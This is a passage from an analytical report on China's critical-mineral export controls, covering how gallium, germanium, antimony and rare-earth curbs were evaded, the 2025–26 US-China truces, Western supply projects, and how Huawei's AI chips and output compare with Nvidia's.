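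Much of the Thai trade went through one corporate family. Thai Unipet, a subsidiary of the Chinese producer Youngsun Chemicals, shipped at least 3,366 tonnes of antimony products to the United States between December and May, about 27 times as much as a year earlier. The buyer was a Texas company, Youngsun & Essen, which had previously bought most of its antimony trioxide from Youngsun Chemicals. The shipping records are not proof that the antimony came from China, but it is hard to think of another source that could have grown so quickly.

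Gallium moved in smaller shipments. Levi Parker, who runs the American company Gallant Metals, told Reuters that he was getting about 200 kg a month from China. Agents bought it from producers, and a shipper relabelled it as iron, zinc or art supplies and sent it through another Asian country. That rate would let a single trader supply about an eighth of reported American consumption. Gallium is so dense that 200 kg fits into about 34 litres, the volume of a small suitcase. Parker wanted 500 kg a month but feared that larger shipments would attract attention.

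The evidence on Belgium is more ambiguous. Wachtmeister found that Belgium bought much more Chinese germanium after the licences began, then none at all from May 2025. Between 2021 and 2024, Belgium supplied 27% of US imports of germanium metal and 57% of US imports of germanium dioxide, so some Chinese germanium may have reached American buyers through Belgium. But Umicore, a large germanium refiner based in Belgium, also needs raw material for itself. It could have used Chinese germanium in Europe and sold Americans germanium from other sources, which would have relieved the American shortage without any Chinese metal reaching the United States. A ban on resale could hardly have prevented this.

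Chinese officials acknowledged the problem in May 2025, when they accused foreign companies of colluding with "domestic lawbreakers" and began a campaign against smuggling and resale. Offenders faced fines, export bans and, in serious cases, more than five years in prison. A lawyer at White & Case told Reuters that the authorities could also prosecute sellers who had not checked the final user carefully enough. The US government had no reason to help, because American law allows companies to buy these minerals from China.

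This kind of policing is easier in a small market because unusual shipments stand out. A country with one smelter and hardly any mines has no obvious use for thousands of extra tonnes of antimony, so Chinese officials could spot the problem in their own trade statistics. The same tonnage of oil would be hard to notice. Licensing also helped, because each application had to say who would use the metal. Gallium is harder to police because a useful amount can travel as an ordinary parcel, but keeping parcels small also limits how much gets through.

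The campaign had some effect. *China Still Keeps Antimony, Germanium Exports to a Strategic Trickle* reports that Chinese antimony exports to Thailand fell by 90% and that total exports of antimony and germanium were among the lowest on record. But American buyers still got antimony. Their oxide imports for 2025 equaled more than half of that year's mine production outside China. Other countries needed antimony too, so some of the American imports probably came from old stocks or from China through other routes.

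### Whether American industry went short

*Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, a study by the Indian think tank Takshashila, gives the most optimistic account. It concludes from American consumption, substitution and prices that China's gallium and germanium controls raised costs without reducing industrial use. Reported gallium consumption fell by about 10% in 2023, then recovered to 19,000 kg by 2025, slightly less than in 2022. American companies bought more metal from Canada, Japan and Germany and made more of their own wafers.

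Steady gallium consumption in the official survey is good evidence that the companies surveyed did not run out, but weaker evidence about American use as a whole. Gallium arsenide is about 48% gallium by weight, so the wafers imported in 2022 should have contained around 200 tonnes of gallium, ten times the consumption figure that is supposed to include them. Either the wafer weights are misleading or the survey misses most of the wafers. Wafer imports had fallen by about three-quarters by 2025, and the survey cannot show whether anyone went short as a result. China's controls were probably not the main cause of the fall, since China directly supplied just under 5% of these imports before the controls, according to Takshashila.

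The study also describes the shift to other suppliers as diversification, which is only partly right. Japan made about three tonnes of raw gallium in 2025, and Canada and Germany made none. Apart from recycled scrap, their exports must have depended mostly on Chinese metal or on stocks of it. China could restrict exports to those countries too. In June 2026, *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (Nurmamat, 2026) reported that China had resumed gallium exports to Japan after stopping them for four months.

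Takshashila's conclusion about germanium has much less support. The USGS has not published American germanium consumption since 2021, and Takshashila acknowledges that this limits its assessment. It argues that companies had stockpiled metal in 2023 and 2024, that recycling and government stocks helped, and that dioxide imports rose in 2025. But Tolcin attributes the extra dioxide to buyers trying to get ahead of possible tariffs on Canada. Net U.S. imports of germanium, counting metal and dioxide together, were about 17,000 kg in 2025, 26% less than in 2024. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *U.S. Imports of Germanium* (2025) found that imports of metal fell even more sharply and were 76% lower in May to July than a year earlier. Germanium was therefore scarcer, even if factories may have kept running on stocks and scrap.

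Some users also had no easy replacement. An executive at Edmund Optics, an American lens maker, told Reuters that germanium has no one-to-one substitute and that using another material means redesigning the product. Schnebele finds no effective substitute for gallium arsenide and gallium nitride in many defence uses. BMO Capital Markets analysts quoted in Industrial Info's *Antimony Finding Its Place in the World's Critical Minerals Footprint* make a similar point about antimony in military products. As with cobalt in jet engines, average consumption is a poor guide to the harm a cutoff would do to the most vulnerable users.

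Before the ban, the USGS had estimated that a complete loss of Chinese gallium and germanium could cost the United States $3.4 billion, or about 0.01% of its yearly output. *China germanium and gallium ban could lead to $3.4B hole* reports that the forecast included a gallium price increase of more than 150%. The price in Europe rose by more than twice that, even though some shipments got around the ban. Those shipments seem to have prevented most of the physical shortage while leaving buyers to pay for the risk and trouble of evading the ban.

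### New plants and promised output

Three years after the first licences, most of the new supply outside China was still only planned. According to the USGS, producers outside China made about nine tonnes of raw gallium in 2025, all in Japan and Russia. S&P Global forecast, as reported by 观察者网, that gallium supply capacity outside China would be about 20 tonnes by the end of 2026, leaving a gap of 678 tonnes for Chinese exports or stocks to fill. For germanium, it forecast 31 tonnes of output and a gap of 177 tonnes.

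| Project | Stage | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Antimony smelter, Montana | Operating | about 700 tonnes in 2025, up from 588 in 2024 |
| Stibnite Hill antimony mine, Montana | Mining began around November 2025 | output not published |
| Stibnite gold-antimony mine, Idaho | Construction began in October 2025 | $80 million in conditional federal funding |
| Gallium recovery plant, Louisiana | Demonstration project, funded in November 2025 | $29.9 million federal grant |
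| Eight gallium projects outside China | Announced | would raise non-Chinese supply to 386 tonnes a year by 2030 |
| Germanium projects in Canada, South Korea and the United States | Planned | would raise non-Chinese capacity to 126 tonnes a year by 2030 |

The Montana smelter's 2025 output, made from imported raw material, was less than 2% of American antimony consumption. Argus Media also describes plans by the Australian company Metallium to recover gallium in Texas from 2,400 tonnes of electronic waste a year supplied by Glencore. The gallium recovered will be a tiny fraction of that tonnage.

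Even if all eight gallium projects succeed, the world outside China would need Chinese suppliers for about 65% of its gallium in 2030, because demand is growing by around 12% a year. The planned germanium refineries would cover about 48% of demand outside China. The founder of Project Blue told Reuters that a large reduction in dependence was possible within five years, but complete independence was much less realistic.

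Takshashila is more hopeful because other countries already know how to make these metals. China leads mainly on cost, so Takshashila expects high prices and government support to bring in competitors. That is plausible, but competitors also have to survive the next fall in prices. Schnebele estimates that China could produce 1,600 tonnes of gallium a year but made only 900 in 2025. That spare capacity is nearly twice the output that the rest of the world has promised for 2030. In April 2026 the United States and Australia pledged more than $3.5 billion for critical-mineral projects, including gallium and germanium, but money for construction will not be enough if nobody guarantees a price afterwards.

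### The ban as a signal and a bargaining chip

Wachtmeister thinks the early controls were mainly meant to deter the United States from restricting more chip technology. The timing fits, especially in December 2024, when China responded to new American chip rules within a day. But the controls did not stop the United States from tightening its rules in October 2023, less than three months after the gallium licences took effect, or again in December 2024. American officials might have gone further without the threat, though there is little evidence of this.

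China gave up little revenue by restricting gallium exports. At the Chinese price of early 2026, its entire 2025 output was worth about $250 million, so the curbs didn't show that Beijing would accept serious losses in a larger fight. But they showed that China had a working licensing system and was willing to use it against a particular country, which made later threats over more important minerals easier to believe.

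A leaky ban can still be useful in bargaining if the government can close some of the leaks when it wants to. The fall in antimony shipments to Thailand suggests that China could close some of them. Beijing also gave up very little when it suspended the ban, because exports still required licences and hardly any gallium was shipped afterwards. The ban's effect on the 2025 truce can't be separated from that of the much larger rare-earth controls China was using at the same time.

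Because the extension is short, the threat remains, and American buyers have a reason to build stocks while they can. It also makes planning harder for companies considering building a refinery, because they can't tell whether they will be selling into a shortage or competing with Chinese metal at a quarter of the price.

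## Rare earths as an answer to chip controls, 2025 and 2026

China banned sales of gallium, a metal that most manufacturers never buy. The licences it imposed on rare earths in April 2025 affected carmakers within weeks, because an ordinary car contains dozens of small motors and sensors that use rare-earth magnets. Later that year, Washington suspended a major expansion of its export controls in exchange for a pause in China's newest ones, a clearer concession on technology controls than any earlier mineral restriction had produced.

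### From the April licences to the October rule

On 4 April 2025 China began to require export licences for magnets containing dysprosium and terbium, and for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Exporters had to declare the final user before shipping, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths*. President Trump had announced steep new tariffs two days earlier, so they were probably the main trigger. But chips played a part too. In *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, Teer (2026) points to an American push for much tighter limits on ASML's exports to China.

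Beijing cut supplies to almost every country, not just the United States. Carmakers in America, Europe and Japan soon reported shortages that threatened to stop production, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. Zou (2026) reports in *The Mineral Bill Comes Due in 2028* that some of them did cut output. Rare-earth prices outside China rose to as much as six times the Chinese level, compared with about three times after 2010.

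The United States and China agreed to a 90-day truce on 12 May and extended it in August until 10 November. The United States made several concessions to get China to resume magnet shipments, including the June deal on chip-design software. It also agreed to keep admitting Chinese students, reversing an announcement from the week before, according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*. CSIS expected the truce to be temporary, and it began to break down in September.

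On 29 September BIS put its Affiliates Rule into effect. Until then, the Entity List restricted only the companies it named, so a listed company could buy through a subsidiary that was not on the list. The new rule automatically restricted any company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). It added their stakes together, so it covered a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another. The rule applied to all goods the Entity List restricts, not just chips, and would have affected thousands of Chinese companies, according to an interview in The Wire China.

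China responded on 9 October by adding five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium) to its licensing system and restricting certain industrial diamonds and lithium-battery technology. It also banned exports of rare-earth processing equipment and refining know-how, according to Quartz's *There's a fragile trade war truce*, and tried to keep skilled Chinese workers from joining foreign projects.

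The most ambitious measure was an extraterritorial rule that would have required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to ship a product between two other countries if listed Chinese rare-earth materials made up at least 0.1% of its value. A $500 motor would have needed a licence if it contained 50 cents' worth of these materials. The rule used the same logic as BIS's foreign direct product rule, which China had long condemned. Baskaran (2025) argued in *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* that it gave Beijing more leverage before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. Enforcing the rule would have been difficult, since few manufacturers know the origin of such small amounts of material. But even patchy enforcement could have done a lot of damage, because a company that guessed wrong could have lost its Chinese supplies.

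### The Busan truce and its extensions

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to suspend their newest measures for a year. CFR's *Trump and Xi Turn Back Clock While China Flexes Its Muscles* lists the other terms, which included a pause in port fees on each other's ships and Chinese purchases of American soybeans. Both governments kept most of their older controls.

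| | Suspended for a year | Kept in force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Affiliates Rule, new port fees, measures against Chinese shipbuilding | Earlier controls on chips and chipmaking equipment |
| China | Rare-earth controls of 9 October, ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Rare-earth licences of April 2025, earlier licences on gallium, germanium and other materials |

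The two governments described China's side of the deal differently. The White House announced that China would issue general licences, which let an exporter supply an approved customer repeatedly without applying each time, and called this the "de facto removal" of all Chinese mineral controls imposed since 2023. *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, a client guide from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, repeated that account. But Teer points out that China never publicly promised to suspend or remove the older controls, and that it approved far fewer general licences than the White House implied.

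The truce did not protect other countries. In January 2026 China restricted exports of dual-use goods to Japan and reportedly slowed or stopped new licence approvals. CSIS says the purpose was to deter Japan from supporting Taiwan. Sanderson (2026), in a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, counts this as the third wave of China's rare-earth controls, after those of April and October 2025. Chinese officials could apply this pressure without a new public ban on rare earths by leaving Japanese applications unanswered.

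Minerals were again on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. Sanderson found the list odd, telling S&P Global (2026) that neodymium had never been part of the April controls and that he knew of no shortage of it outside China. He also thought the wording implied that China would keep its licensing system, and noted that the fact sheet did not mention the pause due to expire in November.

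Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Fulco's *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit* reports that the two sides extended the pause until 10 January 2027 but made no progress on the mineral restrictions still in force. China formally announced its extension on 9 November, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) took effect the same day.

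### What Washington gave up

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is the American concession easiest to trace to rare earths. China announced its October controls ten days after the rule took effect. The two governments then suspended both measures in the same deal and later extended both suspensions to the same date. The Wire China's *The Chokepoint Race* (2025) concludes that the rare earth restrictions forced Washington to delay the rule, and the sequence of events makes that hard to dispute.

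How much China gained is less clear. The German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* argues that Beijing's strategy of "escalating to de-escalate" restored an understanding that negotiators had reached in Madrid in mid-September, two weeks before the Affiliates Rule. On that view, China got a new restriction removed but did not loosen any existing chip controls. That was still a considerable achievement. The rule had been in force for only 42 days, and companies that had started checking who owned their Chinese customers no longer had a legal need to do so.

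The tariff cuts have several other explanations. Trump wanted to calm financial markets and reassure voters in the Midwest, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Between Tactical Easing and Strategic Confrontation*. Soybean farmers there had been losing Chinese sales, which gave Beijing a second form of pressure. The White House also tied its tariff cut to Chinese action against fentanyl. An essay in China-US Focus warns against attributing the Busan meeting to rare earths alone, since both governments wanted a break from the trade war. Rare earths probably made a deal more urgent for Washington, but no one can say how much of the tariff cut they explain.

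The link is weakest for Nvidia's H200 chip, which Trump cleared for sale five weeks after Busan. Trivium China's *Busan trade deal at three months* presents the approval as part of a softer American approach, along with BIS's dismissal of two officials who had worked on technology threats from China. But Nvidia had lobbied hard for these sales, and Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), thinks Trump simply believes in exporting technology to China. Beijing was also reluctant to let the chips in later, so it is unlikely to have traded minerals for them.

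China may also have prevented restrictions that Washington would otherwise have imposed. CSIS argues that rare earths have repeatedly limited how freely the United States can use its export controls and other economic tools. OSW, a Warsaw research centre, predicted in *Trump-Xi meeting* (2025) that Beijing would treat any further measures like those of September as a breach of the truce. The size of this effect is hard to judge, because rules that officials decided not to write leave little evidence.

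In November 2026, BIS issued its new rule on diverted chips and rented computing while the truce was still in force, so the threat of losing rare earths did not prevent it. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated the two leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. But a few days later it extended its suspension of the gallium ban, although it could have retaliated just by letting the suspension expire.

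The Straits Times suggests that China has held back because Xi wants stable relations with the United States before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and because Beijing is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Beijing also seems to trust Trump more than the rest of his government. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China had kept a "re-escalation switch" in case the next chip measure goes further. So far, China has used its leverage to keep one rule suspended but has had less success in deterring new ones. That could change quickly, since the November rule is only weeks old and both suspensions end in January.

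### Which shipments recovered

China sold magnets more freely than the materials for making them, and treated the United States worse than most other customers. The table combines CSIS's figures for yttrium with figures from Silverado, a Washington think tank that tracks Chinese customs data. Silverado (2026) covered compounds and metals in March, and its August 2026 report covered magnets.

| Chinese exports | Earlier period (tonnes) | Later period (tonnes) | Change |
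|---|---|---|---|
| Yttrium to the US | 333 (eight months before the controls) | 17 (April to December 2025) | −95% |
| Rare-earth compounds and metals to the US | 792 (May 2024 to February 2025) | 56 (May 2025 to February 2026) | −93% |
| Magnets to the US | 4,212 (January to July 2024) | 3,521 (January to July 2026) | −16% |
| Magnets to the EU | about 13,000 (January to July 2024) | 15,165 (January to July 2026) | +17% |

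For aerospace companies, the most troublesome shortage was of yttrium, which they use in coatings that stop engine parts from melting. Silverado cites a Reuters report that shortages made some suppliers halt production temporarily. Supplies were also erratic. China shipped 20 tonnes to the United States in February 2026, more than in the last eight months of 2025 combined but less than a third of what it shipped in January 2025. Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade restrictions, reported that no yttrium had reached the United States since Busan, but its count may have ended before February or left out some forms of the metal.

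In May 2026, the month of Trump's visit to Beijing, Chinese shipments of restricted rare-earth compounds and metals to the United States fell to zero, according to Silverado's *China's Global Exports of Rare Earths* (2026). Yttrium exports then rose in July, according to Smith's *China exports to US rise of rare earth critical to aerospace sector* (2026). Silverado's *Rare Earth Trade Report (October 2026)* (2026) reports that by September, shipments of yttrium oxide had reached their second-highest monthly level since the controls began. That was still at the low end of the normal range before the controls.

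Gracelin Baskaran and Max Martin of CSIS calculated in November 2026 that US rare-earth imports were nearly 75% below their level before the restrictions, according to Newsroom America's news item *CSIS* (2026). That drop is smaller than the 93% in the table, and the recovery in mid-2026 may explain part of the difference. The 75% figure probably describes the restricted materials. The United States imported about 18,100 tonnes of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2025, by CSIS's count, and its purchases of the seven restricted metals from China had never exceeded a small fraction of that amount. The controls therefore did their damage by restricting a small part of the trade by weight.

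Japan had even more trouble than the United States getting raw materials. Its imports of the restricted rare earths from China were still minimal in September 2026. The European Union had become the largest buyer, although it too received less than before the controls. Supplies also differed by metal. In April 2026, Silverado (2026) found that China's worldwide exports of dysprosium and lutetium oxide were within their normal range, while those of yttrium and terbium were low.

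Magnet exports recovered much better, partly because the April licences cover only some types. Between January and July 2026, China sold more magnets to the EU, South Korea, Vietnam, India and Thailand than in the same months of 2024. Shipments to the United States fluctuated. MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) reports 512 tonnes for August, 20% less than in July. Shipments returned to a typical level in September. Global Trade Alert interprets this pattern as a policy of divide and rule and suggests that China may be punishing the United States for starting the trade war.

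Punishment plausibly explains the fall in yttrium shipments, but it is a less certain explanation for the fall in magnet shipments. American companies bought more magnets from Japan in 2026, so Chinese shipments may have dropped partly because those companies chose to switch suppliers. But the extra Japanese magnets did not fully replace the lost Chinese ones, and Japanese manufacturers now have trouble getting Chinese materials themselves.

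China also benefits commercially from selling finished magnets while holding back materials. Foreign car factories keep running, which reduces the pressure on their governments to respond, while anyone trying to make magnets outside China has to find metals elsewhere or pay far more for them. This resembles Indonesia's nickel policy, but because China grants licences case by case, it is hard to tell whether it is deliberately protecting its magnet industry.

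### Price floors and new supply

The American government has put far more money into new suppliers than it did after 2010. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, the owner of the Mountain Pass mine in California, and became its largest shareholder. It also lent the company $150 million to expand the site and start separating heavy rare earths there, and promised to buy all the magnets from a planned MP factory for ten years.

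The most unusual part of the deal is a ten-year price floor of $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium, the main magnet metals. If the market price is $70, the government owes MP $40 a kilogram, or $120 million a year on 3,000 tonnes. China can still cut its prices to drive out competitors, but the American government would bear the loss instead of MP. J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs seem to have taken this protection into account when they later provided the company with $1 billion in private financing.

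The price floor protects MP from the kind of price collapse that ruined Molycorp, the mine's previous owner. Neodymium and praseodymium make up about 16% of the rare earths in Mountain Pass ore, so at $110 per kilogram they contribute $17.60 to the value of each kilogram of mixed rare earths. In 2015 a kilogram of the entire mixture was worth about $10. The guarantee also lasts longer than the American manganese-buying programme of the 1950s, but almost no manganese mines stayed open after those purchases stopped. MP will face the same problem when its guarantee ends in the mid-2030s unless it has cut its costs by then.

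CSIS puts the total US commitment to rare earths at more than $7.3 billion, but much of this money is not yet certain. The individual projects it lists add up to about $7.1 billion, of which roughly $5.3 billion is in letters of intent. These letters show that an agency is willing to provide money but don't oblige it to. The $5.3 billion includes $1.6 billion for USA Rare Earth, which plans a mine in Texas and a magnet factory in Oklahoma, and almost $2.6 billion for projects in Australia. Firmer support includes $620 million in loans for Vulcan Elements, an American magnet maker, and $565 million for the Serra Verde mine in Brazil.

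The government has also added $2 billion to the National Defense Stockpile and started Project Vault, a second stockpile for the wider economy. But buying for a stockpile while China limits exports takes scarce material from companies that need it now.

Output has grown more slowly than the funding. Mountain Pass produced 8,900 tonnes of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2025, its highest output in decades, which covered about a third of US consumption. The rare earths in its ore are mostly cerium and lanthanum, so this tonnage is a poor measure of the supply of heavy rare earths. The main advance in heavy rare earths came from Lynas, which in May 2025 became the first company outside China to produce dysprosium oxide in commercial quantities. Lynas could do this only a month after China's April controls because it already had the mine and refinery that Japan had helped finance. Washington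 has promised to buy rare-earth oxides from Lynas, also at a floor price of $110 a kilogram.

Most other projects are years away. Zou writes that none of Washington's new supply deals will be ready before 2028, and according to *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, most projects will need until about 2035 to reach full scale. Some may never reach it. Some of the new companies hope to separate rare earths by chromatography, but CSIS notes that this method has not proved practical for large volumes because neighbouring rare earths are chemically so similar.

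From 1 January 2027, the Pentagon's suppliers may not use rare-earth magnets or materials from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. CSIS doubted in 2026 that they could comply without much more capacity outside those countries. If they cannot, the Pentagon may have to grant exceptions or accept delays in weapons production.

### Whether the coercion backfired

CSIS says that China's controls have backfired by driving other countries to build supply chains without China. Baskaran likewise argues in *China's rare earth clampdown backfired* that restricting sales to Japan, Europe, Australia and South Korea as well as the United States gave them all a reason to coordinate their investments. By November 2026 the second Trump administration had signed more than 40 agreements on critical minerals, though most are not legally binding. Japan and the United States have also discussed border price floors,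 which would raise the price of cheap imports to an agreed minimum.

These changes are real, but they mostly affect what China will be able to do in the 2030s. The same CSIS paper says that China still has significant leverage over mineral supplies. In November 2025, Herndon predicted in *The Rare Earth Pause* that a year's truce would give the United States time to prepare, so that China's rare-earth weapon "won't hit anywhere near as hard" by November 2026. By then, American imports were still far below normal and hardly any of the new plants had opened. Baskaran may well be right if "backfired" means that China will eventually lose customers. But Beijing got the Affiliates Rule suspended first, and it might consider that worth some lost sales ten years later.

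Teer thinks the current response is too narrow even for the long term. Teer considers grants, share purchases and guaranteed sales essential, but they deal with one material at a time. China also dominates magnets, batteries, some specialised chemicals and gases, and, increasingly, older types of chip. If the United States pays to replace Chinese dysprosium, Beijing can restrict something else. Teer therefore wants the United States and Europe to align their tariffs and procurement rules so that buyers favour suppliers outside China across many products, which would give new producers customers as well as subsidies.

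The rare-earth slump after 2011 supports this argument, because new mines opened just as their customers were learning to use less or going back to cheap Chinese metal. MP is less exposed, since the Pentagon has guaranteed its price and promised to buy its magnets. Projects with only a loan or a letter of intent look much more exposed. However, Teer's approach would raise costs for manufacturers, who would have to compete with Chinese rivals that still get cheap materials. It also depends on timing, as the Pentagon's 2027 deadline shows, because telling companies to avoid Chinese magnets does little good until other suppliers can make enough.

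Teer also proposes joint deterrence, in which the G7 countries would threaten to further limit China's access to their markets and to semiconductor technology if it kept restricting mineral supplies. This could work faster than building refineries, since the allies already control the technology. But a threat to tighten chip controls is persuasive only if China believes it can avoid them by supplying minerals, so the allies would have to hold back some restrictions they might want for security reasons. The United States has already made that trade once, when it held back the Affiliates Rule.

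## Chinese substitutes for American AI chips

A threat to withhold AI chips is weaker if the target can easily replace them. By December 2026, one of China's best-known AI companies was using chips from Huawei, the country's largest AI chip designer, to serve its customers. The Chinese government was also keeping out hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips that the US government was willing to let Chinese firms buy. But Huawei was on course to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and about a third of its chips still needed foreign memory.

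### How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's

Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The table combines figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, with Nvidia's published specifications. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, measured here on 8-bit numbers.

| Chip | Position in late 2026 | Processing power (petaflops) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
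|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | In mass production | 1 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Newly in service | 1 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H20 | Weaker chip designed for China | 0.3 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | Legal to sell to China under licence | 2 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | Banned from sale to China | about 4.5 | 288 | 8.0 |

Huawei's 950 has about half the processing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, so Epoch AI puts Huawei four years behind. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 on 4-bit numbers, which many companies now use to run models, but it has only twice the memory bandwidth of the 950DT.

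Whether the gap in processing power or the gap in memory bandwidth matters more depends on the task. Processing power limits how fast a chip can process a user's prompt, because the chip does many calculations for each piece of data it fetches. Bandwidth limits how fast it can generate the answer, because it has to fetch the model's parameters again for each new token (a word or part of a word). Huawei therefore gives the 950PR cheaper, slower memory and uses it for processing prompts, and saves its scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the 950DT.

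Epoch AI assumes Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the Nvidia chip does 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar, but the two offer the same bandwidth per dollar. A Chinese company might therefore pay little extra to generate text on Huawei chips. However, the Huawei price is a guess, and Nvidia's better software increases its advantage in practice.

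Huawei's 950 is in some ways weaker than the chip it replaces, the Ascend 910C, which was Huawei's flagship in 2025. TSMC made many of the 910C's processors, and a teardown found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry, and has about 40% less processor area. The 950PR also has half the 910C's memory bandwidth. Epoch AI counts a 950 as about half an H100 and a 910C as nearly 0.8. The 950 makes up for some of this by working directly with 8-bit and 4-bit formats that the 910C lacked. Even so, Huawei lost a good deal of performance by replacing foreign parts with Chinese ones.

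Huawei's chips also use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the processing power of 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. The data centre runs mostly older Ascend chips. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 per chip, and Nvidia's newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's projection for a building full of 950DTs, due in 2028, works out at about 3.6 kilowatts per H100 equivalent.

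### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Huawei's chips will have the processing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's that of 23 million. Even at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, its chips have only 6% of the processing power of Nvidia's. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, add perhaps a quarter to Huawei's total. Outside China, Google and AMD also design AI chips.

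The estimate depends on where Huawei gets its memory.

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably from the Chinese firm CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last months of 2024, before American controls on it took effect. That stockpile covered much of Huawei's production in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. Epoch AI's figures for smuggled HBM are highly speculative, because it inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

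China's own HBM industry is small but growing quickly. CXMT used about 5,000 silicon wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and analysts expect it to use 100,000 a month in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would still produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. This estimate overstates China's dependence on foreign memory because it leaves out chips like the 950PR that don't use HBM. In 2026, the 990,000 chips with Chinese memory, whether HBM or not, come to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a little over 2% of Nvidia's output.

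The shortage of memory should ease faster than the gap in output. Epoch AI splits the gap into two parts:

output gap = (Nvidia's usable HBM ÷ Huawei's) × (Nvidia's compute per gigabyte ÷ Huawei's)

For 2026, counting only Chinese HBM, this gives 73 × 2.7, or nearly 200. For 2028 it gives about 11 × 9, or roughly 100. China's memory makers would have closed most of the gap in memory supply by then, but Nvidia would get far more computing out of each gigabyte. The 2028 gap is only about 32-fold in total memory bandwidth, rather than processing power, so Huawei's position looks better for work such as writing long answers.

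Manufacturing yield is the other limit. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of working chips is roughly

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the chip. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre processors made with the same defect density would work. The same formula gives 18% for a processor the size of those in the 910C and 35% for the smaller ones in the 950. By shrinking the processor, Huawei can get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer. SMIC's true yields are secret, but the example explains why Huawei accepted a smaller processor.

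Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations. Without EUV machines, SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, so most of the gain has to come from larger processors or more of them in each package. Each failed package then wastes more silicon. From 2030 Huawei hopes to stack layers of circuitry, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips two years earlier.

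Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be a large increase, but still less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected production in 2028. Forecasts this far ahead are uncertain. Somala and Bye (2026) note in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei had presented a faster version of its roadmap only a week before they wrote.

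The largest data centres show a similar gap. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that the Inner Mongolian site, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. In Epoch AI's list of record-holding data centres, a Google site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, so Horinger reached that size two years later. Because the record has been doubling every seven months, a two-year delay leaves Huawei with a small fraction of the leader's capacity. The comparison covers single sites, so it is weaker evidence of each country's total computing power.

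### Joining more chips and using more power

A company with weak chips can compensate by connecting more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine. Nvidia's comparable system links 72. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculates that Huawei's system has almost twice the total processing power, because it has five times as many chips and each is a third as fast as Nvidia's.

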